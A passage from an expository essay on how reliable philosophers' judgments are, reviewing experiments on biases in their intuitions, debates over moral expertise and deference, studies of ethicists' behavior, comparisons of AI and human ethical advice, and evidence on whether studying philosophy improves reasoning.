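Schwitzgebel also described a result in philosophers' favor. He and Cushman had varied whether the person who would die in a story was "you" or someone else. In one story, people without a graduate degree and academics in other fields judged the killing more favorably when they were the victim (3.6 against 4.1 and 4.1 against 4.5, respectively), while philosophers gave nearly the same rating either way (3.9 against 4.0). A second story showed the same pattern, but some others did not. The two researchers left the finding out of their article, partly because it did not seem robust, so it would not appear in a count of published results.

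### Personality and free will

Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, used a validated test of knowledge about the free will debate to verify their participants' expertise. As with laypeople, the more extraverted these experts were, the more they tended to think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true.

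How outgoing a person is has no bearing on whether determinism rules out free will. Still, a link between personality and judgments about free will is weaker evidence of unreliability than an order effect, because one group may be better placed to see the truth. Kauppinen makes a similar point about demographic differences in *Who’s Afraid of Trolleys?*. Liberals in the United States are more likely than others to believe in climate change, but this does not make their belief unreliable. However, an outsider who does not know whether extraverts or introverts are better placed to judge free will has some reason to give an expert's verdict less weight.

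### Five biases at once

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a preregistered online experiment that tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one story, a shark is swimming toward five people, and Carl can save them by making noises that will draw the shark toward himself. A fisherman is in the way and will die if Carl does this. Some respondents were asked whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five people being saved. Others were asked the same question, except that it ended with the fisherman being killed. Both groups knew all the consequences from the story.

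Laypeople's answers differed significantly between these two wordings, but philosophers' did not. A version of the Tversky and Kahneman problem influenced both groups, and was the only one of the five stories that significantly affected philosophers by the study's strict criterion. By a looser criterion, three stories influenced philosophers and four influenced laypeople. The story that tested for actor-observer bias had no significant effect on either group, which is further evidence that this bias is not real. The average effect across all five stories was smaller for philosophers than for laypeople, but not significantly so.

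The philosophers' success with the shark story is the best evidence in these ethics experiments that training can protect against a bias, but it isn't very secure. Replying to a reader, the researchers said that the result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of biases tested, although they would still bet on it replicating. They added that nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist. A philosopher who wanted to claim immunity to a bias would need experimental evidence about that bias in that kind of case.

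### Judgments about knowledge and language

In 2016, Horvath and Wiegmann compared laypeople with epistemologists, philosophers who specialize in the theory of knowledge. When asked whether a little girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, 34% of laypeople agreed that she did, but only 4% of epistemologists. One would expect this sort of gap between novices and experts.

The epistemologists did less well on cases resembling a well-known story in which Henry looks at a real barn in an area that, unknown to him, is full of barn facades. According to textbooks, Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Yet the epistemologists tended to say that characters in stories with the same structure did have knowledge. Either the textbooks are wrong about such cases or the specialists' intuitions about them are unreliable.

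Fischer and colleagues mention another comparison, by Schindler and Saint-Germier, in which philosophers came closer than laypeople to the textbook verdict in three of six cases. Agreement with textbooks is a doubtful measure of accuracy, though, because philosophers write the textbooks and learn from them. Philosophers may also have less bias to resist in cases outside ethics. Ziółkowski in 2021, and a team that included Horvath and Wiegmann in 2023, failed to reproduce the order effect in the case of Mr. Truetemp, who has a thermometer implanted in him.

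Fischer and colleagues studied an earlier step, in which people work out what the description of a case means. A word's usual associations can mislead them at this step, as in Ayer's argument about the bent stick. In philosophy, for example, a "zombie" is a being physically and behaviorally just like a human but without conscious experience, so a reader has to set aside rotting flesh and attacks on the living. The researchers asked academic philosophers and psychology undergraduates to rate the plausibility of short sentences. Their findings suggest that philosophers are better at using concepts in context, but that prominent associations mislead both groups to a similar extent and at similar points. The philosophers were presumably older and had certainly spent longer in education, so even their advantage may not come from studying philosophy.

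### What changes when people study philosophy

People choose whether to study philosophy, so a difference between philosophers' judgments and laypeople's doesn't show that training caused the difference. Researchers at the University of Warsaw therefore followed 226 undergraduates in philosophy and cognitive science for about three years. They asked the students about the same ten cases up to seven times, starting in the first semester.

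The philosophy students' judgments about Gettier's case and the fake barns moved sharply toward the textbook verdicts after that semester, when their epistemology course covered both. The cognitive science students' judgments stayed much the same. The philosophy students showed no comparable move toward the standard view on the Truetemp case, which is also about knowledge but which the course did not cover. Studying ethics had no noticeable effect on judgments about an ethical case that the teachers had not discussed. Students who disagreed with the textbooks at the start were no more likely to drop out, so dropouts don't explain the changes.

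A general skill at judging cases should have carried over to new ones. The researchers think it more likely that students adopted the verdicts their teachers presented as standard. This seems plausible, but the students may also have accepted those verdicts because they heard good arguments for them. The study covered only undergraduates, so a skill that takes a decade to develop would not have appeared. The cognitive science students also took some philosophy courses, which could have hidden part of the effect of training. Still, if the researchers are right, a philosopher's verdict on a famous case is mainly evidence of what philosophers teach.

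### Quick answers and published judgments

Philosophers writing a paper do something different from survey respondents who spend a minute on a trolley case. Kauppinen, like *Forming Impressions*, holds that philosophers' skill with imagined cases depends on a context that surveys remove. He adds that philosophers often revise or reject their first verdicts when these conflict with a well-supported principle or when colleagues object, so their published judgments may be more reliable than their survey answers would be.

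Peer criticism would not help if the whole profession had met the cases in the same misleading order. The philosopher Mike Otsuka raised this possibility in 2008 about a case called Loop, in which the sidetrack curves back toward the five people and the trolley will stop only because it hits the one person on the sidetrack. Many philosophers think diverting the trolley is permissible even here. Otsuka pointed out that Loop entered the literature alongside the ordinary Switch case, in which most people find diverting the trolley acceptable. When he showed undergraduates a similar looping case straight after one that resembled Push, most of those who voted thought diverting the trolley was wrong.

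Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they ended up with. This offers Kauppinen some support, but it cannot rule out Otsuka's worry, because philosophers may not write about the cases in the order they first read them. A show of hands in a lecture is not strong evidence either.

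The experiments therefore count most against philosophers' bare verdicts, such as an opinion given in an interview about a case the philosopher has just heard. They count less against a published judgment that has survived years of objections. But the reason to trust such a judgment would be the criticism it has faced, and nobody has yet measured how well criticism removes the biases in the table below.

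| Bias or influence | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of trolley cases, 2012 | Philosophers, other academics, people without graduate degrees | Similar shifts in all groups, including ethics PhDs |
| Order of trolley cases, 2015 | 497 philosophers, 921 other academics | No significant difference; a trend toward a smaller shift among philosophers |
| "Die" or "saved" wording, 2015 | The same groups | A shift of 47 points for philosophers and 40 for others |
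| Order of cases, effect on endorsing the doctrine of the double effect | Philosophers and non-philosophers, 2012 and 2015 | An effect on philosophers in 2012 but not in 2015 |
| Actor-observer bias | Philosophers and undergraduates | Opposite biases in small samples; no effect in later, larger ones |
| Extraversion | Experts on free will and laypeople | Predicted judgments in both groups |
| Five biases in moral cases | Moral philosophers and laypeople | Gain-or-loss wording influenced both; save-or-kill wording influenced only laypeople |
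| Departure from textbook verdicts about knowledge | Epistemologists and laypeople | Epistemologists did better in some respects but departed from the textbooks on fake-barn cases |
| Misleading associations of words | Philosophers and psychology undergraduates | Similar susceptibility, although philosophers used concepts better |
| Effect of studying philosophy | Philosophy and cognitive science undergraduates | Large changes on some cases that teachers covered; little sign of a general skill |

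## Whether moral philosophers know better what is right

An ethicist whose judgment of a trolley case depends on the order in which the cases are presented could still know better than most people whether eating meat is wrong. Nobody has to answer that question from a first impression, and someone with the time can study it for years. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher who writes about animals and global poverty, argued for moral expertise on roughly these grounds in "Moral Experts", a short 1972 article reprinted in his *Writings on an Ethical Life*.

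### Singer's case and the skeptics

A person deciding whether to eat meat has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and watch for bias, such as that from wanting to eat meat. Singer thinks none of this is easy. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should therefore reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone with neither advantage.

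Leading British philosophers of the previous generation had denied that giving moral guidance was their job. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, describes two of them. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false, so he thought it was a mistake to look to moral philosophers for guidance. C. D. Broad thought that philosophers had no special information about right and wrong. He compared using ethical theory to learn to act rightly with using the mathematics of a ball's flight to learn golf.

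If Ayer was right, there are no moral truths for anyone to be an expert on. Broad's point is easier to answer, because Singer never claimed that philosophers have special information. He claimed that they understand moral concepts and the logic of moral argument, and so handle the same information better. Kai Nielsen, whom Mintz-Woo quotes, denied even this in 1987. He thought philosophers had no technique that a novelist, a lawyer or a historian lacked for dealing with moral problems.

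Mintz-Woo accepts that careful thinking isn't confined to one profession, but replies that moral philosophers at least know more about moral theories and how to apply them. Mintz-Woo also rejects the part of Singer's case that depends on having time to think, arguing that if two people start from the same position and reach the same conclusion, the slower one is not the greater expert. An expert cook, for example, is usually faster than a novice.

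A larger gap in Singer's procedure is that it takes a "basic moral position" as one of its ingredients. A utilitarian and a Catholic theologian could gather the same facts about assisted dying, check themselves for bias with equal care, and reach opposite conclusions. More time and skill would help each apply their position, but might not show either of them that it was wrong.

### Strong and weak moral experts

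Mintz-Woo distinguishes between strong and weak moral experts. A strong expert knows, or at least reliably believes, the correct moral position and reasons from it. A weak expert knows a set of positions that might be correct and reliably infers what each implies given the relevant facts.

The distinction parallels the one logicians draw between valid and sound arguments. In a valid argument, the conclusion follows from the premises. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. For example, the argument "Causing suffering for pleasure is always wrong; eating meat causes suffering for pleasure; so eating meat is always wrong" is valid, but people disagree about whether it is sound.

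Mintz-Woo's argument for crediting philosophers with only the weak kind of expertise goes like this:

1. Moral philosophers have access to much the same information, yet they disagree widely. This is some reason to doubt that they reliably find the truth.
2. A political scientist or a literary critic might adopt the correct moral position just as reliably as a philosopher.
3. Even if one group did hold true moral beliefs more often, there is no generally reliable way to tell which group it is. Michael Cholbi made this point in 2007.
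4. Even if people could identify the strong experts, a moral belief that someone holds only on an expert's word may be defective.
5. Weak expertise avoids these problems, because it doesn't require knowing which position is correct. It requires knowing the main theories and what they imply, which moral philosophers study for a living.

The third step matters most to outsiders. No future event will reveal the right answers, so outsiders could check a moral philosopher's record only against their own moral beliefs, and they would end up trusting whoever already agreed with them.

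*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate moral expertise that ran into a similar difficulty. The program learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definitive verdict per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Anyone using such a program has to choose an ethicist first, and the program can't help with that choice.

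Singer's later description of his own arguments fits weak expertise fairly well. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn people who fail to save a child in a poor country at a similar cost. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict. He admits that a reader could remove the conflict by deciding it isn't wrong to leave the child in the pond.

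Singer tells of two people who responded differently to the same implication of a moral principle. The philosopher John Arthur objected that if people had to make every sacrifice that did more good than harm, they would have to give away organs such as a kidney, which seemed to him too much to demand. Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, read this objection in an ethics class, concluded that losing a kidney was a small sacrifice, and donated one to a stranger. Arthur correctly saw what the principle implied, but that did not settle whether to reject the principle or act on it.

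Mintz-Woo asks what philosophers can offer the public on the most pessimistic assumptions, and doesn't claim to have proved that strong moral experts are impossible. But even weak expertise requires some trust, because the positions that "might be correct" are mainly those that philosophers currently take seriously. If the whole profession has overlooked the right theory, philosophers will work out the implications of wrong theories, however skilled they are.

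### Taking a moral view on trust

The fourth step of the argument draws on a debate about moral deference. Sarah McGrath distinguishes "pure" from "impure" cases. If people decide that fishing is wrong because a biologist tells them that fish feel pain, their deference is impure, because they are deferring about a fact. If they already know all the relevant facts and believe that fishing is wrong only because an ethicist said so, their deference is purely moral. Many philosophers find pure moral deference odd, although deferring about facts is an everyday necessity.

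Alison Hills thinks deferring seems odd because the person who defers doesn't understand why fishing is wrong, even if their belief that it is wrong is true. They may therefore be unable to explain it to anyone or to work out whether catching shrimp is wrong too. If they stop fishing, they do the right thing without understanding why it is right, so in Hills's view they don't deserve full moral credit. Some philosophers go further and deny that a moral belief held purely on someone's word can be knowledge.

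In 2014, David Enoch defended moral deference by pointing to the people a decision affects. Suppose a voter must decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend is a better judge of whether wars are just. If the voter ignores the friend to reach an independent view, the voter accepts a higher risk of supporting an unjust war. It seems wrong to impose that risk on other people for the sake of one's own understanding or moral credit.

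Enoch's reply seems right for decisions with serious consequences for others, and a government's decisions about AI are surely among them. But Enoch assumes that the voter *knows* who the better judge is, and Cholbi argued that people usually can't know this about moral philosophers. So the main obstacle to deferring to them is that it is hard to tell which of them to trust, not that deference would be improper.

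### How ethicists behave

If moral philosophers know more about right and wrong, it might show in how they live. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent several years looking for a difference in behavior. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014) reviews 18 measures that compare ethicists with other philosophers and, in some cases, with professors in other fields.

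Some of these measures recorded behavior directly. The researchers looked up professors' voting records in five US states and sent over 3,000 emails that seemed to come from undergraduates. At conferences of the American Philosophical Association, they counted how often people talked during presentations, let doors slam or left cups behind. Other measures came from a survey, which *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) describes in detail. The respondents were 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

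| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per year, from state records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Registered as an organ donor (self-report) | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave at least 3% of income to charity (self-report) | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal (self-report) | 37% | 33% | 45% |
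| Said that regularly eating such meat is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |

Fifteen of the 18 measures showed no statistically significant difference. The two measures of charity conflicted. Ethicists reported giving more than other philosophers did, but when the researchers promised some people a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey, only the other philosophers became detectably more likely to reply. Ethicists seemed to do worse on one measure. Among relatively obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf in leading academic libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others. This is weak evidence about ethicists, because other people borrow ethics books too.

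Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures, weighting each equally, to look for a small difference that the individual measures might have missed. Ethicists fell short of the assumed standard 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0% of the time. Ethicists were also no more consistent than the others. The average correlation between what people said was right and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

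All this research came from one group, but Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues on most issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, since ethicists held stricter views about meat and reported eating less of it. The American finding that ethicists generally have stricter moral views did not clearly reappear, and on some issues the German-speaking ethicists were more lenient.

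Schönegger and Wagner began their paper with the German philosopher Max Scheler's remark that "signposts do not walk in the direction they point to," quoted in Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019). A doctor who smokes may know exactly what smoking does to the lungs. Likewise, an ethicist may know that eating meat is wrong and lack the will to stop. The findings are evidence against the idea that studying ethics makes people noticeably better, at least in ways that are easy to measure, but they are much weaker evidence about whether ethicists know what is right.

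Conduct can still provide some evidence about an argument. Students who read Singer on famine relief often ask whether he gives money himself, and Leibowitz, a philosopher at the University of Nottingham, thinks teachers are wrong to dismiss the question as a personal attack. Someone who knows an argument thoroughly but never acts on it may have unpublished doubts. However, laziness or self-interest could explain the same behavior, so the evidence is weak, and a reader who can evaluate the argument directly has little need for it.

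Good conduct wouldn't solve the problem of identifying moral experts either. The researchers had to assume that people should vote, answer emails and avoid meat before they could count anyone's lapses. An outsider who judged ethicists by their conduct would have to make similar assumptions, and would again favor ethicists who shared the outsider's values.

### Ratings of moral advice

Another way to compare moral experts with other advisers is to ask people whose advice is better. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times Magazine* column. Nine hundred people recruited online rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. On average, they rated the model's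 advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings of how nuanced the advice was did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that someone reading quickly might reject an answer Appiah had reached after long thought. Ratings are evidence of accuracy only if raters tend to prefer correct answers. But people who could reliably recognize the correct answer to a moral dilemma would have less need of an expert.

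Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar comparison between an older model, GPT-4, and 20 of Appiah's columns published after the model's release. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Eleven of these experts chose between the two pieces of advice and picked the model's 55.5% of the time, too close to half to show a preference in so small a group. This partly answers Marcus, since these raters were not casual readers.

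In their main experiment, with 642 laypeople, the group that saw which advice came from the AI preferred the AI's advice 46.8% of the time, while the group that didn't see this preferred it 53.7% of the time. Both groups read the same advice, so the label alone changed how useful people thought it was. Style may matter too. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, and they acknowledge that they couldn't separate the substance of the advice from how smoothly the model expressed it.

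*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that academic moral philosophers' answers did not score significantly higher than those of members of the public on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. The researchers wrote 12 stories that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones, and both groups explained what mattered in each story, why it mattered and what they concluded. The researchers chose the best answer from each group, and 586 laypeople scored the answers by comparing them in pairs.

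This result comes from only nine philosophers, and the raters often disagreed. On average, about 73% of the people who judged a pair sided with the majority. If eight people chose at random, the larger side would average about 64%. The experiment suggests that laypeople may not notice if philosophers reason better about morality, but this evidence is too limited to show that philosophers reason no better than others.

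### Moral premises in arguments about AI

Philosophers' arguments about AI often combine predictions with moral premises. For example, some argue that human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have come later. This argument depends on how much future lives matter. Singer reports that effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good, give future benefits less weight only when those benefits are uncertain, not merely because they lie in the future.

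A philosopher can show how much depends on this premise. Suppose someone thinks that the value of a life should fall by 1% for every year that separates it from the present. A life saved 500 years from now would then have this value, compared with a life saved today:

1 / 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1/145

Without the discount, the two lives count equally. Someone who accepts the discount has far less reason to worry about the distant future, although an AI disaster next year would still be terrible for the people it killed. The philosopher can add that the discount makes burying waste that will kill 100 people in 500 years less bad than killing one person now. Many readers will find this unacceptable and give up the discount, but they could instead accept this implication and keep it.

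Anyone can check the arithmetic and the waste example without relying on the philosopher's authority. If the philosopher simply declares that the correct discount is zero, outsiders have much less reason to defer. The same applies to the separate premise that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. Weak moral expertise also requires knowledge of the relevant facts, so an ethicist who knows little about AI may be unable to say what any moral theory implies about it.

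Mintz-Woo suggests that how philosophers present such premises should depend on who else is taking part. In a newspaper debate, where others are likely to argue from different moral positions, a philosopher may defend just one. The only philosopher on a government panel should explain what several moral theories imply and where they agree. On AI, that would mean telling officials which precautions make sense even for someone who cares only about people alive today, and which depend on the value of future generations.

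## Whether studying philosophy improves reasoning

A weak moral expert, in Mintz-Woo's sense, mainly needs to reason well from premises, whether or not they are true. The same skill would help with arguments about AI, and philosophers often claim that their subject teaches it. American philosophy departments regularly cite test scores as evidence. Since the 1980s, philosophy majors have done very well on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school, and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which is mostly a test of logic.

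The scores alone don't show that studying philosophy improves reasoning, because good reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy as their major.

An outsider looking for a good reasoner may not care where the skill came from. But if philosophy attracts good reasoners without improving their reasoning, a philosopher's training is no reason to trust them more than an equally clever lawyer or physicist.

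### Students who reasoned well before they started

In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reviewed the research and found no strong evidence either way. A 2007 meta-analysis of 52 studies had found that students in philosophy courses did not improve their critical thinking more than students in other courses.

The best-established difference between people who have studied philosophy and people who haven't is in their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people first think of 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time.

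Prinzing and Vazquez gave a less mathematical version of the test to 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. One question was how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died. The students gave more correct answers than American adults at every level of education, including those with graduate degrees. A week of philosophy is very unlikely to have caused this. However, the study didn't compare them with other students at Chapel Hill, so they may have done better because the university admits good reasoners rather than because good reasoners choose philosophy.

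The same students rated themselves no more open-minded than other adults did, which leaves more room for philosophy to affect that trait. Some evidence also suggests that a course can change how students think about ethics. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* describes a 2023 study by Kerem Oktar and colleagues, who questioned 137 ethics students and 62 psychology students at the start and end of a semester. The ethics students changed their views on controversial questions more than the psychology students did, and came to base them less on intuition and more on analysis. These results don't show whether their new views were better.

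### Comparing students who started with similar scores

A year later, the same two philosophers reached a more definite conclusion in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez 2025). They used surveys of 649,511 students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, at 804 American colleges and universities. The students answered questions at the start of their first year and again at the end of their last. Those who went on to major in philosophy already had higher verbal scores on the SAT, a college admission test, and described themselves as more curious and open-minded.

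To separate this head start from the effect of studying philosophy, Prinzing and Vazquez estimated how strongly SAT scores predict later GRE and LSAT scores. They then calculated what philosophy majors and other students would have scored if both groups had entered college with the same SAT scores. Suppose each extra 100 points on the SAT predicts 60 extra points on the GRE. If philosophy majors entered college 50 points ahead on the SAT, they should finish 30 points ahead on the GRE even if philosophy taught them nothing, so the method subtracts those 30 points. Family income and high school quality mostly affect students before college, so adjusting for SAT scores should remove much of their influence too.

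For the self-reports, the researchers adjusted for students' answers to the same questions in their first year. The "Habits of Mind" questions cover such things as supporting opinions with logical arguments, while the "Pluralistic Orientation" questions mainly measure open-mindedness. The adjusted results were as follows, with ranks among majors that had at least 200 students:

| Measure | Philosophy majors | Other majors | Gap in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy |
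|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | | | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | Higher | Lower | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | Higher | Lower | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. A 33-point gap on GRE Verbal is 0.48 standard deviations only if one standard deviation is about 69 points, which is small for a test scored from 200 to 800. The paper therefore seems to compare the gap with the variation among students who had similar SAT scores. If so, and if scores follow a bell curve, the average philosophy major did better than about 68% of other students with the same SAT scores. That is a noticeable advantage, but many students in other subjects still did better than many philosophy majors.

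Ranking first means less than it seems to. Some majors had so few test-takers that their averages are very uncertain, which may be why pharmacy came second on the LSAT. English majors also seem to have done well on GRE Verbal, so part of the benefit may come from reading difficult texts and writing essays, which other subjects also teach.

### What the adjustment can miss

These students chose their own majors, so the two groups may have differed in ways that SAT scores don't capture. The most obvious is logical ability, since the LSAT mostly tests logical reasoning and the SAT has no section dedicated to it. Students who were unusually good at logic, but not at the skills the SAT tests, might have chosen philosophy and later done well on the LSAT without having learned anything relevant. This makes the LSAT result less convincing than the GRE Verbal result, because the SAT has a section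 close to GRE Verbal.

Luck on the day of the SAT also weakens the adjustment, though probably not by much. If a tenth of the variation in SAT scores is luck, the adjustment misses about a tenth of the groups' original difference in ability. Judging by the study's figures, philosophy majors entered a little under half a standard deviation ahead on the verbal section, so the error would be around 0.05 standard deviations, far too small to explain the gap on GRE Verbal.

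Even students with the same starting point can improve at different rates. An earlier report by Prinzing and Vazquez for the American Philosophical Association, the discipline's professional body in the United States, found greater growth in habits of mind among philosophy majors. Nicolas Delon, commenting on *The Benefits of Studying Philosophy*, a post about that report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, suggested that philosophy may attract students who would have grown more in any major. The 2025 study doesn't rule this out. A second analysis in the study, which weighted students by how likely they were to choose philosophy given their family income, parents' education and other characteristics, produced similar results, but it also adjusted only for what the surveys measured.

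Prinzing and Vazquez also considered whether only the best philosophy students take the GRE and LSAT, whereas in other subjects more average students take them too. If so, high SAT scores should be a stronger predictor of taking these tests among philosophy majors than among other students. They found no sign of this.

The GRE and LSAT scores are also rather old. They come from students who graduated between 1994 and 2004, after which the surveys stopped asking for them. Most of these students took neither test, so the sample for this part of the study is much smaller than the total. Students reported their own scores, and some may have exaggerated. Chris Surprenant, a philosopher at the University of New Orleans, pointed out in Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills* that this would create a false advantage only if philosophy students exaggerated more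 than others, and he saw no reason to think they did.

The self-reported habits of mind are easier to doubt. A reader who worked through the statistics for Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* found the test results fairly convincing, but noted that philosophy students learn that they are supposed to give logical arguments and welcome challenges. They may become more likely to say they do these things without doing them more often.

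David Wallace, another philosopher, proposed experiments that would avoid most of these problems. A university could pay students to sign up for an oversubscribed philosophy course, choose who gets in by lottery, and later test everyone who applied. With more money, researchers could offer likely philosophy majors $50,000 each to toss a coin and give up philosophy if it landed heads. Nobody has run such an experiment yet, but the 2025 study makes it likely that a philosophy degree improves verbal reasoning somewhat, and gives weaker evidence that it improves logic.

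### Judging other people's arguments

The scores in the 2025 study don't measure how well students can defend a view about the world, which is closer to what philosophers do when they write about AI. *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn* (Baron, 1992) reviews a study that did measure this. Kuhn, a psychologist, asked 160 people what causes unemployment, school failure, and prisoners' return to crime. She then asked for evidence, rival explanations, and what someone who disagreed might say. Only about half of the answers gave what she had asked for. When asked for evidence, many people repeated their theory in more detail.

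In the chapter *The role of expertise* (1991), Kuhn studied people with special experience, including five philosophy graduate students whom she regarded as experts in reasoning itself. The philosophers succeeded on every question. Kuhn also showed people evidence that was essentially useless, such as a story about one prisoner that mentioned no possible cause of his crimes. Most people thought it supported their own theory, and only the philosophers consistently pointed out that it was useless. Baron wondered how the philosophers would have responded to useful evidence, since someone who dismisses all evidence would also pass this test. He also noted that they might have reasoned just as well before they started high school.

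Kuhn also interviewed five parole officers, who presumably knew more than most people about why prisoners reoffend. Baron reports that familiarity with a topic made no difference to how well people argued. But Kuhn scored the form of people's arguments, not whether they had found the true cause, so a philosopher with a mistaken theory of crime could outscore a parole officer who knew the real causes.

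Training in formal logic has had mixed results. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver found in 1986 that a semester-long introductory logic course brought no significant improvement on puzzles of this kind, although "if-then" statements are a basic part of such courses. But in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, Stenning (1995) found that logic courses did help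 students with a range of verbal reasoning problems.

Better results have come from argument mapping, in which students diagram an argument with its conclusion at the top and the supporting reasons and objections underneath. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments from philosophy papers. By the end, they answered 2.6 more LSAT logical reasoning questions correctly than at the start. A comparison group of 56 students, many of whom had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't get a place, improved by about 0.5. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and low scorers tended to improve more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimated the seminar's benefit at about 1.5 questions.

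They also had a grader mark essays without knowing who wrote them. Essays by 15 seminar students showed a better understanding of the arguments than those by 44 students from an ordinary introductory philosophy course. This suggests that teaching methods matter a good deal. The seminar students got detailed comments on their work every week, and the study can't separate the effect of these comments from that of the diagrams. Students can get useful feedback on whether they have understood an argument, but not on their intuitions about trolley cases.

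### From better reasoning to better judgments about AI

Psychologists call it "transfer" when learning one task makes someone better at another. Prinzing and Vazquez warned in 2024 that transfer often fails to happen, so students who practice philosophical problems may get better only at philosophical problems. But *Eye gaze patterns reveal how reasoning skills improve with experience* reports that people who practiced LSAT logic games improved on four reasoning tests that looked quite different. The correct answers on those tests, though, depended only on the information given, while a forecast about AI depends on facts that the forecaster has to find.

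Suppose two people agree that a certain kind of AI will become dangerous once developers have a thousand times as much computing power. One thinks computing power doubles every year, and so expects the danger in about ten years. The other thinks it doubles every two years, and expects the danger in about twenty. Both conclusions follow from their premises. Someone with good verbal and logical skills could see where the two disagree, and might ask why a thousandfold increase should be the threshold. To find out who is right, they would need to know about chips, investment and how AI systems respond to more computing power, and be comfortable with uncertain data. Philosophy majors' unremarkable scores on GRE Quantitative give no reason to expect them to be especially good at this.

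Training in other fields may be more useful here. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate training in psychology and medicine greatly improved people's reasoning about statistics and about whether a study's method supports its conclusion. Philosophers can learn these things too, but a philosophy degree doesn't guarantee that they have. According to the commenter Justin Fisher, the data behind the report for the American Philosophical Association show that philosophy majors looked up scientific research more often than other students at the start of college but less often by the end. The report included no statistical test of that change, so the change may not mean much.

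People who do better on reasoning tests also aren't immune to bias, since the "die" and "saved" wordings still swayed philosophers. The philosophers who take part in public debates about AI usually have doctorates, as do many of the scientists who disagree with them. When Prinzing and Vazquez reanalyzed a survey of 678 adults for their 2024 review, people who had studied philosophy did much better on logic and reflection than others with the same level of education, up to a master's degree. Among people with doctorates or professional degrees, the difference disappeared. Nearly everyone in that group got close to the maximum score, so a harder test might still show a difference. So far, there is little evidence that a philosopher with a doctorate reasons better than a computer scientist with one.

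## Disagreement among philosophers as evidence against their reliability

Philosophers who give incompatible answers to the same question can't all be right, however well they reason. Outsiders can therefore use disagreement to check philosophers' reliability without knowing the answers themselves. If half of all philosophers answer yes to a question and half answer no, at most half of them are right.

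### What philosophers believe

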